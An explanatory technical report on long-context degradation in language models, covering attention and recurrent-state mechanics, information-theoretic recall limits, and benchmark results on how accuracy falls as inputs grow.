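# Why language models lose information over long inputs: information bottleneck, noise accumulation and attention saturation

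## How a language model uses a long input

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Its accuracy on a task often falls as the text around the task grows, even when the whole text fits within the model's length limit and contains everything needed for the answer. Researchers call this long-context degradation, or context rot. For example, a model that reliably finds a locker number in a one-page note may miss it when the same note is in the middle of a 400-page file.

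This report considers three competing explanations for why language models lose information over long inputs. The model may compress the input into a representation too small for it, irrelevant material may overwhelm the relevant part, or attention (the operation by which a model draws on earlier text) may be unable to concentrate enough on the relevant part. Each explanation concerns a particular step in the model's computation, so this section describes those steps first.

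### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can handle at once, and it normally covers both the input and the reply. According to OpenAI's documentation page for *GPT-6 Astra*, the model has a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input. Anthropic's help page *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists 1 million tokens for Claude Opus 5.5 and equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so 1 million tokens is roughly 2,500 pages.

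Most language models build on the transformer, an architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position on its own. Both parts add their result to the vector at each position instead of replacing it.

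*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. At any depth, the residual stream at a position is the token's original vector plus everything that earlier layers have added to it. The vector's width ranges from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. A longer input adds one vector for each extra token but does not make any vector wider.

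After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

### Attention for one query

An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. From the residual stream at each position, a head computes three shorter vectors with learned matrices: a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query at the current position with the keys at all positions up to and including that one, and the result determines how much of each position's value it collects. For one query $q$, with keys $k_1, \dots, k_n$ of dimension $d_k$ and values $v_1, \dots, v_n$, the computation is

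$$e_i = \frac{q \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp(e_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp(e_j)}, \qquad y = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i v_i .$$

Here $e_i$ is the attention score of token $i$ (many papers call it a logit). The middle formula is the softmax function, which turns scores into attention weights $\alpha_i$. The output $y$ is the weighted sum of the values. The head multiplies it by one more matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps scores moderate. If the components of $q$ and $k$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that scores of that size would leave softmax with almost no gradient.

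Softmax makes the attention weights for each query sum to one, so a token can gain weight only if other tokens lose it. It also gives every token with a finite score a weight above zero, so even irrelevant tokens contribute something.

For example, in the three-token text "locker 42 is", one attention head might have the query $q = (2, 2, 0, 0)$ at the last position. Since $d_k = 4$, the head divides each dot product by $\sqrt{d_k} = 2$.

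| Token | Key | Score | exp(score) | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| locker | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (0, 1) |
| 42 | (1, 1, 0, 1) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (1, 0) |
| is | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (0, 1) |

Dividing each exponential by their sum, 11.11, gives the weights. The output is 0.67 × (1, 0) + 0.24 × (0, 1) + 0.09 × (0, 1) = (0.67, 0.33). The first coordinate comes entirely from "42", the token needed to answer the question. Such tokens are called evidence, and added text that is irrelevant to the question is called filler.

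If we now insert 97 filler tokens with the same key and value as "is", the score of "42" is still 2, and so is its margin over the filler (the difference between their scores). But the exponentials now sum to 108.11, so the weight of "42" drops to 0.07 and the output becomes (0.07, 0.93). Real heads have larger margins, and real models have many heads, so this toy example shows only the direction of the effect.

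### A memory that grows and a memory that does not

No position attends to later ones, so a token's keys and values never change once the model has computed them. A transformer therefore stores them in a KV cache and reuses them at every later step. The cache grows by the same amount with every token.

Recurrent models, and the closely related state-space models such as Mamba, keep a recurrent state instead: a memory of fixed size that the model updates with each token. Chattopadhyay, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Priming*, write the two designs side by side. Leaving out a term that passes the current token straight through, the recurrent version is

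$$S_t = S_{t-1} A_t + v_t B_t, \qquad y_t = S_t q_t .$$

$S_t$ is the state, $A_t$ determines how the old contents change, and $B_t$ determines how the new value is added. The simplest case leaves the old contents unchanged ($A_t$ is the identity matrix) and stores each value under its key ($B_t = k_t^\top$). Reading the state with a query then returns $\sum_i (k_i \cdot q_t)\, v_i$, the sum of all stored values, each scaled by the match between its key and the query. This is attention without the softmax. To retrieve one value without interference from the others, all the other keys must be perpendicular to the query, and a 128-dimensional space has at most 128 mutually perpendicular directions. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives about 128 associations as the effective capacity of a head whose state is a 128-by-128 matrix.

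Newer update rules use the space better. Gated DeltaNet, for instance, fades the whole state slightly at each step and overwrites whatever it held under the current key. But the matrix stays the same size, and Zhou (2026) proves in *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* that any fixed-size state limits how many facts a model can recall, however long the input.

At 128,000 tokens, a transformer's KV cache can be roughly a thousand times larger than a Mamba-2 model's state. In a comparison of models with 1.5 billion parameters, *When to Think Fast and Slow?* (2026) reports 25.77 gigabytes of cache for the transformer at that length and 26 megabytes of state for the Mamba-2 model at any length. Chattopadhyay and colleagues call the cache an eidetic memory, because it retains each token's representation exactly, and the state a fading memory.

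Hybrid models, which contain both attention and recurrent layers, are no longer niche. *Joint KV-Cache and Recurrent-State Quantization in Hybrid Linear-Attention LLMs* (Shin, 2026) counts Qwen3.5, Kimi Linear and Nemotron among the dominant families of open-weight models that work this way. Qwen3.5-4B has 24 recurrent layers and 8 attention layers. Its cache holds 16,384 numbers per token and its recurrent state holds about 12.6 million in total, so the two are the same size at 768 tokens. At 100,000 tokens, the cache is about 130 times as large as the state. *Key-Value Means* (2026) describes an intermediate design with a compressed memory that can grow more slowly than the text, for instance with the square root of its length.

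### How position enters

Nothing in the attention formulas depends on word order. Shuffle the keys together with their values, and the head's output stays the same. Models therefore need some encoding of position, and the most common one in standard multi-head attention, according to *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026), is rotary encoding. It splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. When the head takes the dot product of a query at position $i$ and a key at position $j$, the absolute positions cancel and only the distance $j - i$ remains:

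$$(R^i q)^\top (R^j k) = q^\top R^{\,j-i} k ,$$

where $R$ is the matrix that performs the rotation for one step. The pairs turn at very different speeds. With the usual settings, as Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, the fastest pair turns by 1 radian per token and the slowest by about 1/10,000 of a radian. The fastest pair has gone full circle after about six tokens, while the slowest needs some 60,000. People often assume that rotary encoding makes scores fade with distance. The same paper shows that this holds only under special conditions: with random queries and keys, the expected score is zero at every distance.

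The slow pairs suggest a fourth possible explanation for long-context degradation. When a model is trained on texts of 8,000 tokens, its slowest pair turns by less than one radian over each text, so a much longer input produces angles, and hence scores, that did not occur in training.

### Where information can go missing

A language model can use a piece of evidence from its input only if four conditions hold. The evidence must be in the stored memory, an attention head must give it enough weight, and its value must remain recognizable in the head's weighted sum. The information the heads collect must then still be recoverable from the final vector, which the model uses to predict the next token.

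The information bottleneck explanation is that a long input must pass through a representation of fixed size, which cannot hold all of it, and later steps cannot restore what is lost. The argument applies straightforwardly to a recurrent model, where the bottleneck is the stored memory. In a transformer with a full KV cache, the stored memory drops nothing, so the bottleneck has to be the final vector. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, start from the fact that the prediction usually depends on that vector alone. This is a much looser constraint than a fixed memory, because the vector needs to hold only what the next token depends on, and the model can go back to the cache for the token after that. The constraint should matter most for tasks such as counting, where the answer depends on many tokens at once.

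The name invites a confusion with the information bottleneck method of Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), from their paper of that title. Their bottleneck is a goal: to find a short code $T$ for a signal $X$ that preserves as much information as possible about some other quantity $Y$. Formally, one minimizes

$$I(X;T) - \beta\, I(T;Y),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another, and $\beta$ sets how much relevance counts against brevity. Machine-learning researchers have used this as a training principle, and *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) reviews that work. There, compression is desirable, because it strips out what does not matter for $Y$. In long-context degradation, compression is a limit that the architecture imposes, and the lost material includes things the answer needed. The two ideas do share one theorem, the data processing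 inequality, by which no processing of $T$ can yield more information about the original than $T$ already contains.

Attention saturation occurs in the attention weights. Scores can rise only so far, while the number of tokens sharing the weight keeps growing, so a head eventually cannot concentrate enough on the evidence. The drop from 0.67 to 0.07 in the worked example is a small case of this. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove the general result in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*: when scores are bounded, every weight must shrink in proportion to $1/n$ as the number of tokens $n$ grows. The proof alone does not determine how soon this shrinkage matters, which depends on the margin.

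According to the noise accumulation explanation, contributions from irrelevant or competing tokens grow in the weighted sum relative to that of the evidence. The sum still contains the evidence, but the later layers can no longer pick it out. In 2017, Vaswani and colleagues described a similar effect, "reduced effective resolution due to averaging attention-weighted positions", and proposed using multiple heads to counteract it.

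Saturation and noise are easy to confuse because a small weight on the evidence leaves a large weight for everything else. They differ in that noise also depends on the values of the other tokens. The 98 filler tokens in the example all had the same value, so their contributions added up to 0.91. If their values had been vectors of length 1 in random directions, most of their contributions would have cancelled, leaving a sum with a typical length of about 0.09. The evidence would then be far easier to read, even though the weight on "42" would still be 0.07.

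A distractor is added text that resembles the evidence or competes with it, such as a second locker number. Adding one distractor token with a score of 1.8 to the original three-token example would lower the weight of "42" from 0.67 to 0.43, about as much as adding six filler tokens would.

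## What gets worse as inputs grow

The usual test of a long context window is the needle in a haystack, which Greg Kamradt released in 2023. The tester places one unrelated sentence in a long document and asks the model about it. Recent models rarely fail. The coding-tool vendor CodingFleet lists scores of 96% for GPT-5.5 and 99% for Gemini 3 on inputs of a million tokens. But the test is easy because the question usually shares its wording with the hidden sentence, and nothing else in the document looks like an answer. When testers change either condition, accuracy falls much more as inputs grow.

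### The first findings

The best-known early result comes from *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2024). *Lost in the Middle* tested models on answering a question from a set of documents and on looking up the value for a key in a long list. Accuracy depended heavily on where the relevant item was, and was highest when it came near the beginning or end of the input and lowest when it was in between.

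RULER, a benchmark that Hsieh and colleagues released in 2024, has 13 tasks that test retrieval, following chains of references, aggregating items from the whole text, and answering questions. According to Mai and Attia's *HELM Long Context*, RULER lengthens the question-answering tasks by adding passages from the same dataset. Longer inputs in these tasks therefore contain more distractors as well as more tokens, and either could lower the score.

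NoLiMa (Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) removed the wording shared between each question and the sentence that answers it. One question asks which character has been to Helsinki, and the only relevant sentence says that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, so the model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki. Accuracy fell significantly as the text grew.

### Changing one thing at a time

When a test's input gets longer, the task often gets harder too. In OpenAI's Graphwalks, for example, a model is given a list of links between nodes and has to search outwards from one of them, so a longer input means a bigger graph. In *Context Rot* (July 2025), Hong, Troynikov and Huber tried to keep the task fixed and change only the text around it. They tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3. Their needle tests used eight input lengths and eleven positions for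 the evidence. They work at Chroma, which builds retrieval software, an alternative to putting everything in the prompt. They published their code, so others can check the results.

The first experiment varied how closely the evidence matched the question. One haystack contained Paul Graham's essays, with a question about the best writing advice from a college classmate. The other contained research papers, with a question about rerankers (programs that re-sort search results). Hong and colleagues wrote eight versions of the evidence for each question. They scored each match with embedding models, which turn texts with similar meanings into vectors that point in similar directions. The scores ranged from 0.445 to 0.829, where 1 is a perfect match.

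With short inputs, the better models answered correctly even when the question only loosely matched the evidence. As the input grew, accuracy fell faster for loose matches than for close ones. The question and evidence stayed the same at every length, so their difficulty cannot explain the decline.

A loose match may give the evidence a smaller margin over the filler, which would fit attention saturation. But an embedding similarity is not an attention score, and Hong and colleagues did not look inside the models. Part of Qwen's decline may come from unfamiliar positions, because the testers stretched its 32,768-token window to 131,072 tokens with YaRN, a method that rescales the rotary encoding.

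The distractor experiment used evidence that closely matched the question, which models generally found at any input length. It then added distractors, sentences that almost answered the question. One gave advice from a college professor, who wasn't the person the question asked about, and another gave the worst advice instead of the best. A single distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and these losses grew with input length. Some distractors also lowered accuracy more than others. In one setup, two of the four appeared in wrong answers more often than the other two.

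When the models failed, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 tended to reply that the text contained no answer, while GPT models were the most likely to give a confident wrong one. Both count as failures in an accuracy score, but they point to different problems. A model that repeats a distractor has found text of the right kind but chosen the wrong sentence, whereas one that abstains may have lost the evidence, or found it and been too cautious to answer.

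A model's own mistakes can also become distractors, because they stay in the context during a long session. *The State of Context Engineering* (Breunig, 2026) recounts a case from Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. While playing an early Pokémon game, the model spent many hours looking for tea to give to a guard who wants lemonade in that version and tea only in the 2004 remake.

### The surrounding text

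Evidence might be harder to find when it is about the same subject as the text around it, but the results are mixed. In Graham's essays, models found the evidence about rerankers more easily than the evidence about writing, which was more similar to the essays (0.529 against 0.368). In the research papers, the subject made little difference, even though the gap in similarity was larger (0.654 for the evidence about rerankers against 0.394 for the evidence about writing).

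This may be partly because the reranker evidence tended to match its question more closely (0.521 to 0.829, against 0.445 to 0.775 for the writing evidence). The closer match would make it easier to find in both haystacks, widening the gap in the essays and narrowing it in the papers.

Sentence order had a more consistent effect. Hong and colleagues shuffled the sentences of each haystack without changing its length or topic. All 18 models were better at finding an out-of-place sentence in the shuffled text than in the coherent essay, though one might expect it to stand out more in the essay. The researchers do not know why, but the number of tokens cannot be the reason.

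Hong and colleagues cite a related result from Latent List, a test in which the model tracks a fixed number of operations on a Python list. Padding the program with operations that cancel each other out hurt accuracy more than padding it with print statements. Both kinds of padding leave the answer unchanged, but the cancelling operations look like the ones the model has to track.

In a more realistic experiment, Hong and colleagues used LongMemEval, a set of questions about past conversations between a user and an assistant. They tested models on 306 full histories, averaging 113,000 tokens, and on extracts of about 300 tokens containing only the relevant parts. Every model did better on the extracts. Reasoning before answering improved both scores, but the models still did better on the extracts.

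The Claude models had the widest gap, largely because they abstained. When asked how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomato saplings, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the dates were not in the history, although they were. This comparison isolates the effect of length less well than the needle tests, because some of the full histories also contained distractors.

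### Copying a repeated word

In one task that required no search, models had to copy a text that repeated one word up to 10,000 times, with a single different word somewhere in it, such as "apples" in a run of "apple". All the models did worse as the text grew, though even the longest version would take up only a small part of a million-token window. Instead of copying a 5,000-word text, Qwen3-8B wrote that it needed a break and might go to the beach. Gemini models typically began to produce words that were not in the original once its length reached around 500 to 750 words.

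In the copying task, Claude and GPT models were most likely to put the odd word in the right place when it came early. Hong and colleagues found no notable difference between the eleven positions in the needle test. Unlike the needle test, the copying task also requires a longer reply as the input grows, so an early mistake in the reply can cause later ones.

### How the findings have aged

Newer models have since replaced most of those 18. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (November 2026) retested 50 widely cited claims about language models on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each claim, they fitted a trend line to the effect by release date, then divided its value for September 30, 2026 by the effect in the original paper. A ratio of 1 means the effect is as strong as it was, and 0 means it is gone.

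Queen and Zou call a claim expired if at most a fifth of the original effect remains. By that standard, 22 claims have expired, 17 have weakened, 8 persist and 3 have grown stronger. One expired claim is that models have difficulty finding facts in the middle of long contexts.

This fits the lack of a position effect in Hong and colleagues' needle test, but it does not mean that models have stopped losing accuracy on long inputs. The position effect can weaken on average while remaining strong in some models. Google introduced the first million-token window with Gemini 1.5 Pro in early 2024, after the original finding, so repeating the original setup does not test inputs of that size. The finding also concerns position rather than length, so a model could be equally accurate at the beginning, middle and end of a text and still be less accurate at all three when the text is longer.

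Position effects are also hard to measure. In *Lost in the Evidence?*, Parapar (2026) repeated such experiments with recent models that answer from retrieved documents and found that the choice of questions was a major source of variation. A small set of questions can hide or exaggerate an effect of document order. Hong and colleagues' needle tests used only two main questions, so their finding of no position effect is tentative.

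### Telling near-copies apart

A harder retrieval test is multi-round coreference resolution (MRCR). The model reads a long artificial conversation in which the user makes the same request several times, for example for a poem about tapirs. It must then reproduce one particular reply, such as the second poem, with a given string of characters in front. According to Mai and Attia, an answer without the string gets zero, and any other answer gets a score for how closely it matches the correct text.

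In the eight-needle version, the conversation contains eight such requests. The seven other replies are strong distractors because only the order of the replies shows which one is correct. A model that picked one of the eight at random would be right 12.5% of the time and get some partial credit when it was wrong.

The scores below from OpenAI and CodingFleet are for inputs of 512,000 to a million tokens. AI Insight Log's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context* repeats Anthropic's figures for a full million, so the rows are not strictly comparable.

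| Model | MRCR score, eight needles | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | AI Insight Log |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.0% | CodingFleet |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.8% | OpenAI |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.1% | AI Insight Log |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.6% | AI Insight Log |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32.2% | CodingFleet |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.9% | AI Insight Log |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.5% | AI Insight Log |

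Scores on this test still fall as inputs grow, though much less for the strongest model. Between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5%, about 18 points more than in the longer range. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% in the shorter range and lost less than four points in the longer one. OpenAI reports each model's best score at any level of reasoning effort, and its table has no MRCR scores for Claude or Gemini models.

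Comparing successive models may reveal more about causes. GPT-5.5 scored twice as high as GPT-5.4, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored less than half as high as Opus 4.6. Both GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 accepted inputs of a million tokens, so a large window does not guarantee a high score. Differences in training are a plausible cause of these changes, but changes in architecture cannot be ruled out from the scores alone.

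CodingFleet describes the drop in Opus 4.7 as a deliberate trade-off for honesty. If so, the newer model may have declined to answer where the older one guessed, and its score could have fallen without any loss of information.

### Combining scattered evidence

Models score much lower when they have to combine many pieces of information. Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA*, a benchmark from the company Wisedocs, tests models on long, fragmented medical records of the kind that insurance reviewers read. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest pass rate, at 43.9%. GPT-6 Astra, which gets a nearly perfect score on MRCR, has a pass rate of 41.7%.

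These pass rates are not broken down by length, so they cannot show that long inputs are the problem. Combining medical records might be just as hard if the records were short. AbsenceBench, which Fu and colleagues released in 2025, provides more direct evidence about length. It tests whether a model can recognize that a passage is missing from a text, and Hong and colleagues report that performance falls as the input grows. A missing passage has no tokens for attention to concentrate on, so the model has to compare the text it has with what should be there.

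Long-running agents can also lose information when a session fills the context window, because the software may replace earlier text with a summary. This differs from context rot because the missing text is no longer in the input. OpenAI acknowledges that these summaries can leave out details such as why an earlier fix failed. In its coding tool Codex, GPT-6 Astra can now keep notes and search earlier context windows.

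### Facts to be explained

An explanation of long-context degradation has to account for these findings:

1. Some models can find one distinctive fact among a million tokens almost every time.
2. Adding filler makes the same evidence harder to find, especially when its wording is only loosely related to the question.
3. A few distractors can do substantial damage, and they do more in longer inputs.
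4. Shuffling the filler improves accuracy even though the number of tokens stays the same.
5. Models can fail to copy a repeated word at lengths far below their limit.
6. The weakness in the middle of the input has largely faded, and successive models with similar windows can score very differently on near-copies.

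## Compression into a fixed-size memory

The information bottleneck explanation applies most strictly to recurrent models, state-space models and linear attention (attention without the softmax), because they can't recover a fact once it drops out of their fixed-size state.

### Writing, forgetting and reading

Zhou writes the update for all of these models in one form:

$$S_t = G_t \odot S_{t-1} + U_t .$$

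The model forgets through the gate $G_t$, which multiplies each entry of the old state by a factor, usually between 0 and 1. It writes $U_t$, which in most designs is the product $v_t k_t^\top$ of the token's value and key. It still reads from the state with $y_t = S_t q_t$.

The designs differ mainly in the gate. Plain linear attention has a gate of ones, so stored values never decay. RetNet multiplies the whole state by the same constant at every step. If that constant is 0.99, a stored value keeps 37% of its strength after 100 tokens and 0.004% after 1,000. Gated linear attention (GLA) and Mamba-2 compute the gate from the current token, so they can learn what to keep.

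DeltaNet is more selective. Its gate is an ordinary matrix product and not an entry-by-entry one, as in the formula that Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*, give for it:

$$S_t = S_{t-1}\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top .$$

If $k_t$ has length 1, reading the new state with $k_t$ returns $(1-\beta_t)\,S_{t-1}k_t + \beta_t v_t$, a blend of the old value and the new one. With $\beta_t = 1$, the new value completely replaces the old one. The write leaves values stored under perpendicular keys unchanged, but keys in practice overlap, so each write also disturbs the values stored under similar keys.

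### An upper limit on recall

Researchers had noticed the weakness before anyone proved a general limit. According to *KDA+* (2026), *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi et al., 2024) showed that no fixed-size state can reproduce arbitrary inputs word for word. Also in 2024, Arora and colleagues used an architecture called Based to measure how much recall a model gives up for speed, but they did not prove that the trade-off was unavoidable.

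Zhou's proof uses a recall task. The model reads $n$ pairs, each a key and a value drawn at random from a vocabulary of $V$ tokens. It then receives one of the keys and must return its value. Because the question comes last, the model has to store every pair.

Suppose the state has $B$ bits. It then cannot carry more than $B$ bits of information about the values:

$$I(v_1, \dots, v_n; S) \le B .$$

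Naming one value correctly takes $\log_2 V$ bits, and somewhat fewer if the model may sometimes be wrong. Fano's inequality says how many fewer. If the model errs with probability at most $\varepsilon$, its answer must contain at least $(1-\varepsilon)\log_2 V - h(\varepsilon)$ bits about the true value, where $h(\varepsilon)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $\varepsilon$. This entropy is never more than 1, so Zhou replaces it with 1. The answer comes from the state, so by the data processing inequality the state must contain at least as much:

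$$I(v_i; S) \ge (1-\varepsilon)\log_2 V - 1 .$$

The values are independent, so the state needs this amount for each of them separately. Adding up over $n$ pairs and comparing with $B$ gives

$$n \le \frac{B}{(1-\varepsilon)\log_2 V - 1} .$$

A state of 128 × 128 numbers at 16 bits each holds 262,144 bits. For a vocabulary of 50,000, $\log_2 V$ is 15.6, and with 10% error the denominator is 13.05, so the state can support at most about 20,000 pairs.

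The formula does not include the length of the input. An input of 40,000 tokens has room for 20,000 two-token pairs, all of which might fit in the state. An input of 400,000 tokens has room for 200,000 pairs, of which at most a tenth could fit.

Zhou presents the result as a triangle of three properties: constant computation per token, constant memory, and recall that grows in proportion to the input. None of the 52 architectures he classifies has all three. The proof uses only the size of the memory, and it assumes that the pairs are random and the question is unknown. Ordinary text takes fewer bits to store because it is full of regularities. A model that sees the question first, or rereads the text after seeing it, can ignore everything irrelevant to the question, but rereading takes extra computation each time.

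For whole models the limit is very loose. The recurrent layers of Qwen3.5-4B hold about 12.6 million numbers. At 16 bits each, the limit would allow about 15 million pairs, more than any current context window can hold. If such a state fails on a much shorter input, the theorem alone cannot explain the failure.

### Why trained models recall fewer pairs

Zhou also trained small two-layer models on the recall task, with a vocabulary of 32, and counted how many pairs each could recall at 90% accuracy. In sequences of 32 tokens, the transformer recalled 10 pairs, GLA 9, plain linear attention 3 and Mamba 1. The fixed-state models all used less than 0.1% of what the bound allows. According to Zhou, they fall this far short because the bound assumes a perfect code, while a real model also needs its state for positions, filler and the structure of the task.

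However, the percentage is not very informative because the test was too small. Zhou's format needs at least three tokens per pair, so a 32-token sequence has room for only 10 pairs, while the bound for GLA's state was above 18,000. Even a perfect score would have been below 0.1% of that bound.

With a state of the same size, GLA handled 9 pairs in 32 tokens but only 4 in 64 tokens. The state had room for more than 4 pairs, but the longer input had more filler between and around the pairs, which the model had to read without damaging the state.

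Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026) give a better account of the gap in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, which works out how small Mamba models solve the task. The model compresses each key to $N$ numbers and each value to $D$ numbers, and adds their product to a state of $N \times D$ numbers. When the researchers projected this state back onto the vocabulary, they recovered the original table of keys and values.

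The compressed keys are nearly perpendicular, but not quite. Reading with one key therefore returns the right value plus a faint trace of all the others. The traces have random signs and partly cancel, so with $N_f$ facts they add up to noise of about $\sqrt{N_f/(ND)}$ times the strength of the correct value. The right token has to beat the largest noise among all $V$ candidates, and that maximum grows with $\sqrt{2 \ln V}$. The probability of a correct answer is then roughly

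$$p \approx \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{ND}{N_f}} - \sqrt{2\ln V}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. In these models the bottleneck and noise accumulation are hard to separate, since a state that is too small shows up as noise in every reading.

The formula gives the size of state that each fact requires:

| Recall | Numbers per fact, vocabulary of 1,024 | Numbers per fact, vocabulary of 50,000 |
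|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 25 | 35 |
| 99% | 37 | 49 |

Doubling the number of facts doubles the state required, while making the vocabulary almost 50 times as large increases it by only about a third to a half. Fano's bound also grows linearly with the number of facts and logarithmically with the size of the vocabulary.

Koren and colleagues trained models with many combinations of $N$ and $D$, and recall rose from failure to near perfection along the predicted curve. When they split the state between layers, only the total dimension mattered. Recall was about 38% with one layer of state dimension 12, two of 6, three of 4 or four of 3. With vocabularies of up to 50,000, recall fell somewhat faster than the formula predicts. They kept the best of several training runs for each size, so the results show what a state can hold rather than what training usually achieves.

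For the 128 × 128 state, the formula gives about 465 facts at 90% recall. A more exact version, which adds $N$ to $N_f$ in the denominator, gives about 340.

Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) measured a similar number in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*. Their models recalled about one pair for every 32 numbers in the state with a vocabulary of 8,192, and one for every 36 with a vocabulary of 32,768. At the second rate, a 128 × 128 state yields about 455 pairs, compared with the 20,000 that Fano's inequality permits. The models recall about 0.4 bits of values per number in the state, though each number could hold 16 bits.

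Accuracy declined smoothly as the number of pairs grew, as expected from interference. Recall hardly changed when Lindqvist and Orvieto kept the state size fixed and varied the number of parameters from 0.27 million to 4.4 million.

### Capacity that ordinary training leaves unused

Even at one in 36, a full-sized layer can hold many facts. Lindqvist and Orvieto predicted that a single layer with the state size of their 340-million-parameter language models could recall about 3,600 pairs. They trained such layers on 4,096 pairs in a context of 16,000 tokens. DeltaNet recalled 3,442 pairs and plain linear attention recalled 3,018.

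Language models with the same kind of layer fell far short of this after normal training. In one test, a model read a passage and then predicted each token of an exact copy, with the correct previous tokens always supplied. For a passage of 2,048 tokens, a softmax transformer predicted 95.4% of the tokens correctly and DeltaNet 56%. At 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet scored about 50%, roughly what it scored without seeing the passage.

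After fine-tuning on copying, the same DeltaNet model reached 99.8% at 4,096 tokens, with a state of the same size. More training on longer passages brought it to 98% at 16,384. So the state could hold the passage, but before fine-tuning the model had not learned to store and read it. Fine-tuning also reduced the model's accuracy at predicting ordinary text when the source was absent, from 49.4% to 22.4%.

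Ordinary text may give models too little training in recalling earlier context. Lindqvist and Orvieto found that only 1.7% of tokens complete a rare two-token sequence that has already occurred in the same context. In the last fifth of training, they repeated some sentences within the context and gave more weight to predictions that benefit from distant text. Accuracy at extracting facts from documents rose by an average of 18.5 percentage points across four recurrent designs, but the models became slightly worse at predicting text in general.

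Ordinary questions can hide the weakness. In a test based on TriviaQA, the researchers replaced the answer in the document and checked whether models gave the replacement. Asked the original question, the models scored nearly the same. The transformer gave the replacement in 16.4% of cases and Kimi Delta Attention, the best of the recurrent designs, in 14.4%. The gap widened when the prompt instead ended with the four words that came before the answer in the document, with the transformer at 73.8% and Kimi Delta Attention at 60.3%.

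Gates can also reduce how much a layer retains. When copying 4,096 random tokens, a plain linear attention layer got 91.4% right, while a Kimi Delta Attention layer with a state of the same size got 48.5%. Many of the Kimi layer's gates never learned to stay close to 1, so they kept erasing what the layer had stored.

Forgetting is not always harmful. Every token matters in a random string, but most of a long document is irrelevant to any particular question. In *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (2026), gated linear attention recalled more pairs as its state grew, but the ungated version solved only the smallest task, whatever its state size. Lindqvist and Orvieto, however, found ungated linear attention among the best at a very similar kind of task. Differences in training probably explain the conflict, which is a reason to treat low recall in any single experiment as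 a minimum for what the architecture can do.

Researchers can also examine a model's internal vectors to see what it uses. Sun and Hsieh (2024, *How much do contextualized representations encode long-range context?*) trained six models of about 500 million parameters. They shuffled the earlier part of a long text and measured how far the vectors for the last tokens moved, correcting for how similar a model's vectors are to each other in general.

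In the purely recurrent models, Mamba-2 and mLSTM, shuffling distant text barely changed the vectors, which shifted sharply only when the shuffling came close to the final tokens. In hybrids, the effect built up gradually over the whole text. The recurrent models' results are consistent with a memory that mostly retains recent context, but a fixed-size state cannot be the only cause of this pattern, because the Llama 3.1 transformers also depended mainly on nearby text. Shuffling also changes the order of words without removing any, so a vector that barely changes may still reflect which words occurred, if not their order.

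### What a few attention layers recover

Hybrid models avoid part of the problem by keeping a KV cache in some of their layers. Wang and colleagues trained 72 models with different designs and proportions of attention. They used RULER to measure recall in the 1.3-billion-parameter models, which had a context of 4,096 tokens. The averages below cover four recurrent designs and exclude two others, RetNet and HGRN, which recalled almost nothing even with attention layers.

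| Recurrent layers per attention layer | Average recall score | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|
| No attention layers | 0.256 | 0.356 |
| 24 | 0.338 | 0.341 |
| 12 | 0.340 | 0.352 |
| 6 | 0.390 | 0.425 |
| 3 | 0.397 | 0.436 |
| Transformer | 0.423 | |

With one attention layer for every three recurrent ones, the average hybrid closed more than four fifths of the gap to the transformer, and the Gated DeltaNet hybrid slightly outperformed it. Scores on general language benchmarks barely changed with the ratio, ranging from 0.472 to 0.480, so those benchmarks alone would not reveal the benefit of keeping attention. The models were small and had short contexts, and Wang and colleagues leave open whether the same ratios suffice at 128,000 tokens.

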